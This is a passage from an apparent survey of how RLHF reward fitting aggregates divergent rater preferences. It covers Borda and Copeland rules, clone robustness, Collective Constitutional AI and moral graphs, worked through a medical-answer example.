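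Raters' beliefs about the purpose of the task can also affect their labels. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite studies in which people changed their answers when they thought a system would learn from them, sometimes overriding their own judgement to teach it a norm. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) that stressful working conditions could also shift raters' preferences, but they have not yet tested this.

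### Descriptive and normative questions for AI judges

AI models can also respond differently to questions about facts and questions about what should happen. In *Beyond Demographic Discrimination*, Bhargava, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2026) gave six language models 697 scenarios about areas such as hiring, housing and education. Each scenario had two people with identical qualifications but different demographic characteristics. The researchers asked who was likely to get the better outcome (a descriptive question) and who should get it (a normative question).

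A model might predict that an employer will discriminate but recommend treating the candidates equally. One measure of this separation is the share of scenarios in which a model treated both people equally when asked what should happen, minus the share when asked what was likely. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 0.55 and 0.52, so their answers often changed with the question. GPT-5.5 averaged −0.14, so it predicted equal treatment slightly more often than it recommended it. Part of this difference came from an instruction to select one candidate, which appeared only in some of the prompts asking what should happen. Without that instruction, GPT-5.5 averaged 0.02.

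Removing a single cue word, such as "should" or "likely", from a simplified prompt also changed a model's average by as much as 0.46 and altered the ranking of the models. When choosing between equally qualified candidates, all six models tended to choose whichever came first. An AI judge comparing two similar responses could have the same bias. Bansal and colleagues guarded against it by asking GPT-3.5-Turbo about each pair in both orders and recording a tie if its choice changed.

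Bhargava and colleagues' contrast differs from the one in the experiments on meals and dogs. Predicting a hiring decision and reporting whether a candidate has some feature are different tasks, and different answers can both be reasonable. The models were also making decisions about people rather than judging AI outputs. The results make it plausible that an AI judge's labels depend on the type of question, but they don't show whether it would find fewer violations, as people did, when asked directly about a rule.

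*The Culture Within* (2026) compares people and AI judges, on a small scale, on whether a response fits a documented cultural norm, which is close to a question about rule-following. Three people provided 105 labels for 65 responses, and 59.0% of the labels marked the response as fitting the norm. For two AI judges, based on the Gemma and Qwen models, the figures were 48.6% and 49.5%. When an AI judge disagreed with a person, the AI judge was stricter about 86% of the time. This could mean that AI judges are less likely to give the benefit of the doubt, but there were only about 15 disagreements per judge, and the comparison did not include a version that asked only about the responses' features.

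## What a single reward fitted to pooled rankings represents

Raters who classify an answer differently still contribute to a single score for it, and the fitting method determines what that score represents.

Under idealised conditions, a Bradley-Terry fit ranks outcomes by their *Borda score*, the average probability that a rater prefers an outcome to another in the comparison set. The score is named after Jean-Charles de Borda, who proposed a voting method in eighteenth-century France in which each voter gives a candidate one point for every candidate ranked below it. With three candidates, a first place earns two points, a second place one and a last place none. A candidate's Borda score is its points divided by the maximum possible.

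### Why the fit follows Borda scores

Halpern and colleagues give a short proof, which is simplest when developers have unlimited data, compare every pair of outcomes equally often and let each outcome take any score.

Let p(y, z) be the share of raters who prefer y to z. Let σ(d) be the share that the Bradley-Terry formula predicts when y scores d points more than z. The average loss for this pair is

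−p(y, z) × log σ(d) − (1 − p(y, z)) × log(1 − σ(d)), with d = r_y − r_z

If the score r_y rises slightly, this loss changes at the rate

σ(r_y − r_z) − p(y, z)

Raising the score therefore reduces the loss when the model predicts too few wins for y, and increases it when the model predicts too many. At the best fit, no small change in r_y can reduce the total loss, so these differences must add up to zero across all the other outcomes:

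sum over z ≠ y of σ(r_y − r_z) = sum over z ≠ y of p(y, z)

The right-hand side is y's Borda score multiplied by the number of other outcomes. The fitted model therefore matches each outcome's average win rate exactly, even if it mispredicts individual pairs.

It remains to show that a higher Borda score means a higher reward. Add ½ to both sides, as if y had also tied with itself. The left-hand side becomes f(r_y), where

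f(t) = sum over all z of σ(t − r_z)

This function is the same for every outcome and always increases with t. An outcome with a higher Borda score has a higher value of f, so it must also have a higher reward.

Halpern and colleagues trace the balance condition in this proof to Ernst Zermelo's 1929 work on tournament results. Zermelo and several later authors assumed that a single hidden scale had produced the results. Siththaranjan and colleagues dropped this assumption. In their version, p(a, b) is the probability, across hidden contexts, that u(a, z) is greater than u(b, z), with a tie counting as half. The proof still works because it doesn't depend on why a rater made a choice. It also works if developers add a penalty on large scores, which guarantees that a best fit exists. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives a version without the penalty and reaches the same ranking.

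In the notation v_i(c_i(y)), p(a, b) is the share of raters for whom v_i(c_i(a)) > v_i(c_i(b)). Any combination of descriptions and values that produces the same shares therefore produces the same rewards.

### The pooled order in the worked example

In the blood-pressure example, 60 of the 100 raters prefer Full to Cautious, 60 prefer Full to Refusal, and all 100 prefer Cautious to Refusal. Each answer can receive up to 200 points from the raters.

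| Answer | Points from the 60 | Points from the 40 | Borda score | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 60 | 80 | 0.7 | 1.55 |
| Full | 120 | 0 | 0.6 | 1.24 |
| Refusal | 0 | 40 | 0.2 | 0 |

The rewards put Cautious first, although most raters prefer Full. No set of scores could match all three shares. A 60% preference implies a lead of about 0.4 points, so Full would have to lead both Cautious and Refusal by 0.4. Those two answers would then have equal scores, yet every rater prefers Cautious to Refusal. The best fit spreads the error across the three pairs:

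| Comparison | Share of raters | Share the model predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Full over Cautious | 60% | 42% |
| Full over Refusal | 60% | 78% |
| Cautious over Refusal | 100% | 82% |

Full's average win rate is 60% in both columns, as the proof requires. But the model predicts that 58% of raters prefer Cautious to Full, when only 40% do. Policy training can magnify this error. If both were equally likely at the start, strong optimisation (β = 10) would make Cautious more than 20 times as likely as Full.

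If all 100 raters had classified Full the same way, they would all have ranked it first, as information, or all ranked it last, as unlicensed advice. The fitted order is Cautious, Full, Refusal, which no rater would give under either classification.

If a share p of the raters classifies Full as information, its Borda score is p, while Cautious scores 1 − p/2 and Refusal scores (1 − p)/2. Full comes first if p is above two thirds and last if p is below one third. Between those values, the pooled order matches neither unanimous order. With 60 raters in the larger group, only seven others would have to reclassify Full as information to put it first, and a modest effect of question wording could change that many answers.

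The result also depends on how often developers compare each pair. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (2026) notes that the rewards may not match Borda scores if some pairs come up more often than others. In the worked example, Full would get the highest reward if raters compared it with Cautious more than twice as often as each of the other pairs. This could happen without any change in raters' preferences or descriptions if developers sampled answers from a model that rarely refuses. Near-duplicates in the comparison set can also shift the scores, because they change what each answer is compared with.

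### When the scores match average utility

Siththaranjan and colleagues show that a single reward fitted to pooled rankings orders outcomes by average utility, or how much each is worth to people on average, if hidden context acts like random noise on each outcome. The noise must be independent from one outcome to the next, have the same distribution for each, and satisfy a mild technical condition that normal and uniform noise both meet.

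Differences in how raters describe an answer can easily break this assumption because some answers are more open to interpretation than others. In the worked example, raters agree about Cautious and Refusal and differ only about Full.

Siththaranjan and colleagues explain the difference by showing that a Borda score is an average of percentiles. The calculation replaces each rater's utility for an outcome with the outcome's position among all the outcomes, then averages those positions across raters, so it ignores the size of a gain or loss. In their Pell Grant example, a poor student's large benefit can therefore count for no more than a rich student's slight annoyance. They add that ignoring extreme values could also be useful, because catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

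The reward can misrank outcomes even when the majority prefers the one with more average utility. Siththaranjan and colleagues give a counterexample with nearly the same shares as the worked example. Outcome a has utility 10 for 60% of people and 0 for the rest. Outcome b has utility 3 for 90% of people and 1 for the rest, while c has utility 2 for everyone. The average utilities are 6, 2.8 and 2, and in every pair a majority prefers the outcome with the higher average. The Bradley-Terry fit still ranks b above a, because 90% of people prefer b to c, while only 60% prefer a to c.

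They also tested the theory on simulated data, where each outcome was a number from 0 to 1. An outcome below 0.8 had a utility equal to its number. An outcome at or above 0.8 had a utility of either twice its number or zero, with equal probability. Average utility therefore rose steadily from 0 to 1, while the Borda score fell sharply at 0.8. The learned scores closely followed the Borda scores.

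A better algorithm could not solve the problem in general. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the order of average utilities from comparisons like these, even with unlimited data. The worked example shows why. Suppose all raters value the four descriptions on the same scale, and consider three possible scales:

| Health information | Cautious answer | Refusal | Unlicensed advice | Average for Full | Full's place by average |
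|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 2 | 0 | 6 | First |
| 10 | 8 | 2 | 0 | 6 | Second |
| 10 | 8 | 7 | 0 | 6 | Last |

Each scale produces the same 300 comparisons and therefore the same fitted rewards. Fitting numerical ratings by least squares would recover the averages, but only if raters reported their utilities accurately on a common scale.

Halpern and colleagues report bounds on how much average utility a developer could lose. The bounds assume that utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that each rater chooses by a Bradley-Terry formula, where a parameter η measures how reliably raters choose the option they value more. In the worst case, the ratio of the best outcome's average utility to the Borda winner's grows at least in proportion to η and at most in proportion to η². The loss on ordinary data may be much smaller.

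Average utility is also a questionable target when raters disagree about how to describe an output. The average for Full combines its value as health information with its value as unlicensed advice. If the raters later agreed that Full was health information, they would all value it at 10, so the earlier average of 6 would not represent anyone's considered view.

### Taking the majority vote first

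Before training, developers sometimes record only which answer in each pair most raters preferred. Halpern and colleagues note that many prominent projects do this and treat the minority votes as noise. The fitted reward then ranks answers by *Copeland's rule*, which counts how many head-to-head majority votes each one wins.

In the worked example, Full beats both Cautious and Refusal by 60 to 40, and Cautious beats Refusal by 100 to 0. Counting these wins ranks Full first with two, Cautious second with one and Refusal last with none. An ordinary fit to the same 300 records ranks Cautious first.

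Taking a majority vote in effect adopts the larger group's description of Full, and the ranking is the same whether 51 or 99 raters saw Full as health information. An ordinary fit puts Full first only when at least 67 raters see it that way. When 51 to 66 do, the two methods rank different answers first, so a majority vote that looks like routine data cleaning can decide which answer the policy learns to give.

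Developers can also approximate Copeland's rule by changing the loss. *Differential Voting* (2026) proposes a "soft Copeland" loss that levels off once one outcome has a clear lead over another, so a very large majority counts for little more than a clear one. As the smoothing shrinks, the result approaches Copeland's count of wins minus losses. Choosing the standard loss therefore means choosing one voting rule among several.

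Comparison data still limit that choice. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, among rules that assign points to each rank, a developer can calculate only Borda's method and versions that rescale its points from pairwise shares alone. Counting first places, for example, requires fuller rankings. If one rater ranks three answers b, a, c and another ranks them c, a, b, every pair splits evenly, just as it would if the rankings were a, b, c and c, b, a. But a has no first places in the first case and one in the second.

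### When all the scores depend on the same features

The Borda proof assumes that each outcome can take any score. A real reward model is more constrained because it uses the same parameters to score every text.

Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, studied a simple form of this restriction. They represent each outcome as a fixed list of numerical features and calculate its reward as a weighted sum of those features. The method learns only the weights. They then check the resulting ranking against two conditions:

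- *Pareto optimality* requires the ranking to put A above B whenever every rater prefers A to B.
- *Pairwise majority consistency* applies when one ranking agrees with the majority on every pair and some set of weights can produce it. The method must then choose that ranking.

When each outcome can take any score, the Bradley-Terry fit satisfies Pareto optimality. In the worked example, everyone prefers Cautious to Refusal, and Cautious gets the higher reward. But even with unrestricted scores, the fit fails majority consistency, because the majorities support the order Full, Cautious, Refusal and the rewards put Cautious first.

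Ge and colleagues prove that the Bradley-Terry fit can fail both conditions when rewards must be linear in the features. The result holds for a broad class of convex losses, even if the developers know every rater's complete ranking.

Their counterexample is easier to follow with concrete features. Suppose each answer has scores for specificity and courtesy. Answer A scores 2 and 1, B scores 1 and 1, and C scores 0 and 0. Each answer has a near-copy that is very slightly less specific, and C's copy is also slightly more courteous. Sixty per cent of raters like both features equally. The other 40 per cent dislike specificity and don't care about courtesy.

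Everyone prefers C's copy to C. The 60% like the extra courtesy enough to outweigh the lost specificity, and the 40% like the lower specificity. But most of the comparisons are between answers that differ much more. In these, 60% of raters prefer A to B, B to C and A to C, so the best fit spaces the three answers evenly. Their specificity values of 2, 1 and 0 are already evenly spaced, so the fit gives specificity a weight of about 0.27 and courtesy almost none. Since C's copy is slightly less specific, it gets a lower reward than C, even though every rater prefers it. The two rewards are so close that this mistake adds very little to the loss.

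Ge and colleagues next tried penalising the model only when it disagreed with a majority. This restores majority consistency but can still violate Pareto optimality. They prove that when rewards are linear, every rule that uses only the direction of each majority has this problem. Sometimes no set of weights can reproduce all the majority decisions, so the rule has to reverse at least one. It treats a 51% majority the same as a unanimous one, so it may reverse the unanimous decision.

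One proposed method satisfies both conditions. It fills the ranking from the top. For each position, it considers the outcomes that some set of weights can place there and chooses the one with the most majority wins. It also rejects any ranking that contradicts a unanimous preference. The method requires knowing which preferences are unanimous and which outcome the majority prefers in each pair, so developers would have to estimate both from a sample of comparisons.

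These theoretical results show that failures can occur but do not measure how often, and Ge and colleagues did not try to outperform existing RLHF methods. Their model keeps the features fixed, while developers often train a reward model's internal representation along with its final layer. Halpern and colleagues report that later work extended the failure of Pareto optimality to richer reward models. The restriction to shared features is therefore a separate source of error that can distort rewards even when raters agree.

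### Several acceptable answers to one prompt

A reward can rank one answer below another even if raters would accept both. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) examines how often this might happen and gives the example of a question about when Malaysia became independent. One answer is 1957, when the Federation of Malaya gained independence, and another is 1963, when Malaya joined Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore to form Malaysia. A rater could accept either answer, depending on what they take "Malaysia" to mean.

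The study used 107 prompts based on topics from Malaysian online discussions, with three AI-generated responses to each. Twenty Malaysians took part, with three judging the responses to each prompt. They marked each response as acceptable or not, and could accept any number. For 85 prompts (79%), at least two of the three raters accepted more than one of the responses. Chua and colleagues argue that choosing a single winner would hide this support for the other answers.

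The 79% figure is weak evidence that raters interpreted the prompts differently. Participants accepted 625 of the 963 responses they judged, or about 65%. If each person had accepted each response at random with that probability, about 80% of prompts would still have had more than one majority-supported answer. The result may mainly show that participants were fairly lenient.

The raters' written explanations are more informative. For a prompt about solidarity with Gaza in the workplace, all three raters accepted a response with pragmatic advice. Two also accepted a response that weighed moral principle against career obligations, explaining that it balanced the two and gave realistic options. But Chua and colleagues chose these examples as illustrations, so we can't tell from them how common such cases are.

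The researchers also report that choosing a single winner made the first response position look dominant. The first response won on 57 prompts, the second on 36 and the third on 14. Yet each position had majority support on 73 to 80 prompts. Part of this contrast could come from how they broke ties, since 44 prompts had no unique winner.

The study by Chua and colleagues shows a limit of comparison data, which record that a rater preferred Cautious to Full but not whether the rater would have accepted both. It doesn't show that RLHF would eliminate the other acceptable answers, because they did not train a reward model. A reward model scores every response, and the penalty for drifting from the starting model can keep several responses in use.

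### The case for Borda scores

Borda's method is defensible because, as Halpern and colleagues explain, it favours answers that many people find acceptable over answers that divide them. In the worked example, nobody ranks Cautious last, while 40 raters rank Full last. A developer building a medical assistant for the public might well prefer the answer with no strong opponents.

*Non-Borda elections under relaxed IIA conditions* (Gendler, 2024) summarises a more formal defence by the economist Eric Maskin. A traditional condition in voting theory requires the choice between A and B to depend only on how each voter orders those two. Maskin argues that a voting rule should also be able to count how many candidates a voter places between them, because this gives some information about how strongly the voter prefers one to the other.

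The 60 raters who prefer Full rank it directly above Cautious, so each gives Full a one-point advantage. The 40 who prefer Cautious rank Refusal between the two, so each gives Cautious a two-point advantage. These advantages total 80 points for Cautious and 60 for Full, so Cautious wins.

*Good election rules with more than three candidates are Borda* (2024) proves that, when there are more than three candidates, Borda's method is the only rule that satisfies Maskin's condition, treats all voters alike and respects unanimous preferences. For exactly three candidates, as in the worked example, Gendler found rules besides Borda's that satisfy Maskin's condition and other sensible requirements. The theorem therefore doesn't single out Borda's method for a comparison set of three answers.

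Critics object that the method rewards bland answers over distinctive ones that some people love and others dislike. Siththaranjan and colleagues also point out that it can give raters a reason to misreport their preferences. If 21 of the 60 raters who favour Full falsely ranked Refusal above Cautious, Cautious would drop from 140 points to 119, and Full, still at 120, would move into first place.

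Differences in how raters describe an answer also weaken Maskin's argument. The 40 raters put Refusal between Cautious and Full because they think Full is unlicensed medical advice. If they saw Full as health information, they would rank it directly above Cautious, as the other 60 do. Their two-point preference for Cautious over Full therefore depends on how they classify Full, but the Borda score counts it as a strong preference between the answers themselves.

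## What happens when one outcome is listed under several descriptions

So far in the blood-pressure example, each answer has had one entry, which raters described differently. A comparison set can also contain several entries that describe the same outcome in different words. This is likely with language models because, as Halpern and colleagues explain, a model's responses to a prompt cluster around a few kinds of answer, each with many variants that differ only in phrasing, order or length. The number of variants that reach the raters depends largely on how developers sampled and filtered the responses, and it can change the reward.

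### Four versions of the same answer

Suppose the developers add three paraphrases of Cautious, so that raters compare six responses. The 60 raters who see Full as health information still rank it first, then the four versions of Cautious, then Refusal. The other 40 rank the four versions of Cautious first, then Refusal, then Full. The raters split evenly between any two versions of Cautious.

Each version of Cautious now wins half its comparisons with the other three versions, 40% of those with Full and all of those with Refusal. Its Borda score, the average of these five win rates, is

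(0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.4 + 1) / 5 = 0.58

Full wins 60% of the time against every other entry, so its score stays at 0.6. Cautious scored 0.7 before its paraphrases were added and now comes second, although the raters' preferences have not changed. The fitted rewards are 2.50 for Full, 2.43 for each version of Cautious and 0 for Refusal.

The extra entries can reverse which answer is more likely under the policy. With one entry per answer, strong optimisation (β = 10) made Cautious more than 20 times as likely as Full. If the four versions of Cautious together start out as likely as Full, the same optimisation makes Full about twice as likely as all four combined.

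Paraphrasing the other answers changes the scores too:

| Comparison set | Cautious | Full | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| One entry for each answer | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Three paraphrases of Cautious added | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.08 |
| Three paraphrases of Full added | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.32 |
| Three paraphrases of Refusal added | 0.88 | 0.60 | 0.38 |

Whether Cautious ranks above Full depends on how common refusals are in the comparison set. Against a refusal, Cautious wins 100% of the time and Full 60%, a difference of 40 points. Against a version of Cautious or Full, Full does 10 points better than Cautious if two versions of the same answer count as a tie. Cautious therefore ranks above Full only if refusals make up more than a fifth of the set. They were a third of the original set and are a sixth of the set with four versions of Cautious.

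### Independence of clones

Voting theorists call near-identical candidates *clones*. Under the strict definition, which Tideman introduced in 1987, a group of candidates are clones if no voter ranks an outsider between any two of them. The four versions of Cautious meet this definition. A voting rule has *independence of clones* if adding or removing a clone never changes whether a particular outsider wins. It may change which clone wins, but not whether a clone wins.

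Conitzer and colleagues give the example of a group choosing between two restaurants, where a Chinese restaurant beats an Indian one by 52% to 48%. Someone then lists the Chinese restaurant's two floors as separate options. If its supporters split evenly between the floors and the option with the most first choices wins, the Indian restaurant wins with 48% against 26% and 26%. Conitzer and colleagues note that Borda's method also badly violates independence of clones. They add that near-identical options are probably much more common among chatbot responses than among restaurants.

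In *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) prove that the standard Bradley-Terry fit has the same weakness. In their counterexample, three groups of raters judge responses a, b and c, and a gets the highest reward. Adding an exact copy of c, the lowest-ranked response, puts b first. This happens because 64% of raters prefer b to c but only 45% prefer a to c, so the copy adds one comparison that favors b and one that counts against a.

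Exact copies are easy to find and merge before training. For near-copies, Procaccia and colleagues define a property called *robustness to approximate clones*. It requires that for any tolerance δ, however small, there is a distance ε such that adding a response within ε of an existing one has only these effects:

- The new response and the existing one receive rewards within δ of each other.
- No existing response's reward changes by more than δ.

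This is stricter than the property from voting theory because it applies to every reward, not just the winner. The definition also assumes that the data reflect the raters' true preference shares. With only a few comparisons, a near-copy can add useful information about the original, and the rewards should then change.

### Giving crowded responses less weight

Procaccia and colleagues propose a weighted version of the fit. It represents each response as a point in a space of possible responses, where similar responses lie close together. The weight of a response, w(y), is the share of the space that lies closer to it than to any other response in the comparison set. Responses in a crowded region divide that region between them, so each gets a smaller weight.

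In their example, responses at three corners of a unit square, (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1), have weights of 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. A new response at (0.9, 1), close to the third corner, gets a weight of about 0.395, and the weight at that corner falls to 0.025. Together the two have 0.42, only a little more than the corner had alone. The weights at (0, 0) and (1, 0) fall slightly, to 0.34 and 0.24.

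The weighted fit then minimises

−sum over x, y of w(x) × w(y) × p(x, y) × log σ(r_x − r_y) + (λ/2) × sum over x of w(x) × r_x²

As before, p(x, y) is the share of raters who prefer x to y, and σ is the Bradley-Terry formula. The last term penalizes large rewards, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The fit ranks responses by a weighted Borda score, in which comparisons with crowded responses count for less.

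The proof that this fit is robust to approximate clones has three steps. First, adding a response at a small distance ε from an existing one changes the weights of the other responses by an amount at most proportional to ε. Second, an exact copy would share the existing response's weight and leave every reward unchanged, and a near-copy's preference shares differ from those of the existing response by an amount at most proportional to ε. Third, the penalty on large rewards limits how far these small changes can move the best fit, so the rewards change by an amount at most proportional to √ε.

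In the worked example, suppose the similarity measure gives a third of the space to each kind of answer. Each version of Cautious then has a weight of one twelfth. The weighted scores match those from the original three-answer set, and Cautious returns to first place.

But a different measure could give a different result. Cautious comes first only if refusals have more than a fifth of the total weight. If refusals are short and all look alike, a developer might represent them as a small region of the space, and Full would win. Halpern and colleagues point out more generally that the guarantee holds only relative to a chosen embedding, distance measure and reference space. The developer no longer has to find every duplicate but must still decide when two responses count as close.

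The guarantee also assumes that small changes in a response cause only small changes in how much each rater values it. Formally, the difference in a rater's reward for two responses can be at most K times the distance between them, for some fixed K. This assumption can fail when raters put responses into categories. Changing "the usual range is" to "you should take" barely alters the text of Full, but a rater could then see it as unlicensed advice instead of information. If the rater's reward jumps at that boundary, no K satisfies the assumption. The weighted fit could then treat two responses as near-duplicates even though raters see an important difference.

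Procaccia and colleagues tested both fits on responses to the prompt "Describe Paris". They used GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, to write descriptions focused on food, art or romance, and then to simulate three types of rater with different interests. In a second dataset, they added "restaurants" as a fourth topic, which produced near-copies of the food descriptions. Each dataset had 1,000 comparisons.

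With the standard fit, adding the new topic changed which topic had the highest average reward, from romance to art. With the weighted fit, the average rewards barely changed and romance stayed first, including when the researchers defined the space of possible responses differently. The demonstration used simulated raters, a single prompt and data designed to contain clones. Procaccia and colleagues say it doesn't show how often clones cause trouble in practice.

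Their theory also requires many comparisons of each pair, whereas in ordinary RLHF data a response may appear only once. They suggest grouping similar responses and treating each group as one option, but someone must again decide which responses are the same. Maximal lotteries, a voting method that skips the reward model and chooses a probability for each response, do not avoid the issue either. Halpern and colleagues report that exact clones do not affect the method's results, but adding an approximate clone can change them, however close the match.

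### Collective Constitutional AI

Duplicates are even harder to avoid when members of the public write the options, because they will word the same view differently and may use the same words for different views. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes how Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, dealt with this. Their project built on Constitutional AI, a training method in which an AI judge compares responses using a written list of principles called a "constitution".

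The researchers recruited 1,002 US adults, chosen to represent the population by age, gender, income and region. They left out people who had never heard or read about generative AI. Participants used Polis, an online platform where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and can add their own. The researchers supplied 21 initial statements, and participants had to vote on 30 before writing one, which reduced duplicates. Participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

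The researchers then made a series of decisions about what counted as the same statement and what belonged in the constitution:

1. Moderators removed duplicates along with nonsensical, offensive, irrelevant and unintelligible statements, and reworded some others. This left 275.
2. A program sorted participants into two opinion groups by their votes. Each statement's score was the share of the first group that agreed with it multiplied by the share of the second.
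3. Two people separately split the statements into distinct ideas and settled their differences by discussion. The team kept the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 ideas, the number in Anthropic's existing constitution. The lowest score that qualified was 0.723.
4. Three people separately merged similar statements, again settling disagreements by discussion.
5. The team rewrote each result as an instruction that began "Choose the response that".

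The scoring rule favours statements with support in both groups. If 90% of one group and 80% of the other agree with a statement, it scores 0.72 and narrowly misses the cut. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process is still a kind of majority rule. The score protects a minority that forms one of the two groups, but gives little protection to a minority spread across both. If 90% of each group agrees with a statement and the other 10% rejects it, the statement scores 0.81 and enters the constitution.

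Agree-or-disagree votes handle paraphrases better than comparisons do, because participants can agree with every version of a popular statement, so a paraphrase doesn't take votes away from the original. Repetition can still cause problems when the principles become training data. In Constitutional AI, the judge is given a prompt, two responses and some of the principles, and its probability of choosing each response becomes a record for the reward model. An idea that appears in several principles can therefore influence more records. Huang and colleagues merged statements to avoid giving an idea extra weight just because several people had submitted it. Anthropic's own constitution, by contrast, was repetitive and used the word "harmless" six times.

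The fourth and fifth steps also changed what people had voted for. The researchers combined a statement asking for thoughtful and truthful answers with another asking for honest information, producing a principle that asked for all three qualities. No participant voted on the combined version. They also turned "AI should be respectful" into an instruction to choose the "most respectful" response, although someone who wants an assistant to be respectful might not want it to be as respectful as possible.

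In the blood-pressure example, a principle that the assistant shouldn't give medical advice permits both Cautious and Refusal. If the team rewrote it to tell the AI judge to choose the response with the least medical advice, the judge might prefer Refusal, even though all 100 raters prefer Cautious.

The researchers trained one model on the public constitution and another on Anthropic's, keeping everything else the same. The first model showed less social bias on all nine dimensions of a standard test. But the researchers had no direct measure of whether it followed its principles, and *C3AI* (2025) notes that nobody had yet investigated how closely such models follow a particular principle.

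Some of the differences suggest that the model had to infer what a principle covered. The public constitution put more emphasis on objectivity and impartiality. The public model explained why the evidence supports the moon landing, while the other model refused to answer. But the public model also declined more often to give opinions on political questions. Huang and colleagues consider this consistent, since impartiality can mean following the evidence on factual questions and not taking sides on political ones. The principle does not specify which questions are factual and which are political.

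Huang and colleagues report that participants mostly agreed with one another. On their index of polarisation, where 0 means everyone votes the same way and 1 means an even split, the median statement scored 0.25. Some of this agreement may depend on vague wording. All 100 raters in the worked example could agree that an assistant shouldn't give unlicensed medical advice, but they would still disagree about whether Full does so. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that people may agree on a general principle but not on how to apply it, and suggest showing participants examples of model behaviour.

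### Values cards and the moral graph

Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, criticise Collective Constitutional AI for treating loosely worded comments as values. Their examples from the statements it collected include "The AI should be fun" and "The AI should always do the right thing". Two people who vote for a comment like these may have different values in mind.

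Their alternative starts with an interview. They recruited 500 Americans, representative by age, sex and political affiliation, and each chose one of three situations: a Christian girl considering an abortion, a parent whose son won't do his homework, or a user asking which weapons the rioters of 6 January 2021 used. A chatbot based on GPT-4 asked what an AI system should consider when responding. If a participant gave a slogan, it asked about real choices they had made and what they had focused on. It then summarised the answers in a *values card*, with a title, a short description and a list of those considerations. Participants could edit the card until they were satisfied, and 97% ended up with a card.

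The cards separate ideas that people often describe with one word. "Honesty", for example, could become a card about matching claims to the evidence, avoiding misunderstandings, or speaking in a way that feels true to oneself. A vote for "honesty" on Polis could mean any of these. The case study had 85 values after deduplication. Since about 485 people had produced a card, deduplication must have removed at least 400 cards, so the result depends heavily on which cards counted as the same.

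Participants then compared the values by reading short stories, written by GPT-4, about a person who moved from one value to another in a particular context, such as advising someone in distress. Each participant read three stories and judged whether the person had become wiser, rather than choosing the value they preferred. If a majority agreed that the person had become wiser, the researchers drew an arrow from the first value to the second. They call the resulting network of 85 values and 100 arrows a *moral graph*.

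They used PageRank, an algorithm developed to rank web pages, to find the leading values for each context. A value scores highly if many arrows lead to it, especially from other high-scoring values. Duplicates can also distort this ranking. If four cards express one value and each has an arrow to a second value, the second value gets four arrows instead of one. If the four cards express the wiser value, the arrows that should lead to a single entry are split among them.

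The researchers leave training on the graph to future work. To show how the graph might guide a model, they had GPT-4 match each stage of a conversation to a context in the graph and answer according to the winning card. Unlike Collective Constitutional AI, this study did not turn its votes into training data.

About 89% of participants felt well represented, and a similar share thought the final graph was fair even if their own value wasn't voted the wisest. But GPT-4 had a lot of influence on the outcome. It interviewed participants, grouped related values and wrote the stories, with instructions to make each change look like a plausible gain in wisdom. Participants may have agreed partly because the stories were persuasive. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that the method is open to bias from the model.

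They also found that participants were just as likely to endorse a card written for a different situation (38.3%) as one written for the situation they had chosen (38.2%). They interpret this as evidence that the cards apply beyond their original situation. The result could also mean that many cards are so general or appealing that people would endorse them anywhere, which was the researchers' complaint about the statements on Polis.

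Klingefjord and colleagues argue that many conflicts over values are illusory, because people use slogans or have different contexts in mind. A participant who begins with "Abortion is murder" can end up with a card that people on the other side find reasonable. This may uncover common ground. But the participant may still believe abortion should be illegal, and a card about how to support someone in distress doesn't record that belief.

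### Merging too much and merging too little

Anyone who combines stakeholders' statements can err by merging statements that differ in substance, or by keeping several versions of one view and counting it more than once.

Suppose stakeholders write the principles for the medical assistant, and an AI judge applies one randomly chosen principle to each comparison of Full and Cautious. It chooses Full under "give people the health information they ask for" and Cautious under "do not discuss doses". If each principle is listed once, the two answers win equally often and get the same score. If the first is listed in three wordings and the second in one, Full wins 75% of the time, which implies a lead of about 1.1 points.

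Conitzer and colleagues suggest that developers could treat principles as voters and AI responses as candidates. Repeating a principle is then like letting one voter cast several ballots, which always adds weight to that principle's side. The effect of repeating a response is less predictable, because the copy can raise or lower the original's position, as the paraphrases of Cautious and Refusal did. Weighting responses by similarity would therefore not correct for a repeated principle.

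The opposite mistake is to count support that doesn't exist. Suppose 60 people want the assistant to tell users to check with a doctor, and 40 want it to leave doses to doctors. An editor might merge these into "refer users to a doctor instead of discussing doses". The new principle appears to have 100 supporters, but 60 of them never asked the assistant to withhold doses. They might have been happy with a version of Full that ended with a referral.

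A stricter test for sameness merges fewer views that differ but leaves more duplicates in the set. The choice of test also gives power to whoever makes it, whether a moderator, a researcher or a language model.

Voting records can help, because they show whether participants treat two statements alike. If many people agree with one and reject the other, the statements shouldn't be merged. But often few participants have voted on both. Participants in the Polis exercise cast about 38 votes each, and 275 statements remained after moderation. If each person had voted on 38 statements at random, only about 20 people would have voted on both statements in a given pair.

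Matching votes don't prove that two statements mean the same thing either. Nearly everyone may agree that an assistant should be honest and that it should be polite, yet these are different principles. The strict definition of clones has the same limitation because it depends only on how voters rank the candidates. Huang and colleagues suggest testing how sensitive the results are to decisions like these. For the medical assistant, developers could merge the statements or responses in several defensible ways, repeat the fit each time, and check whether Full and Cautious change places.

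## How description differences show up in trained reward models and policies

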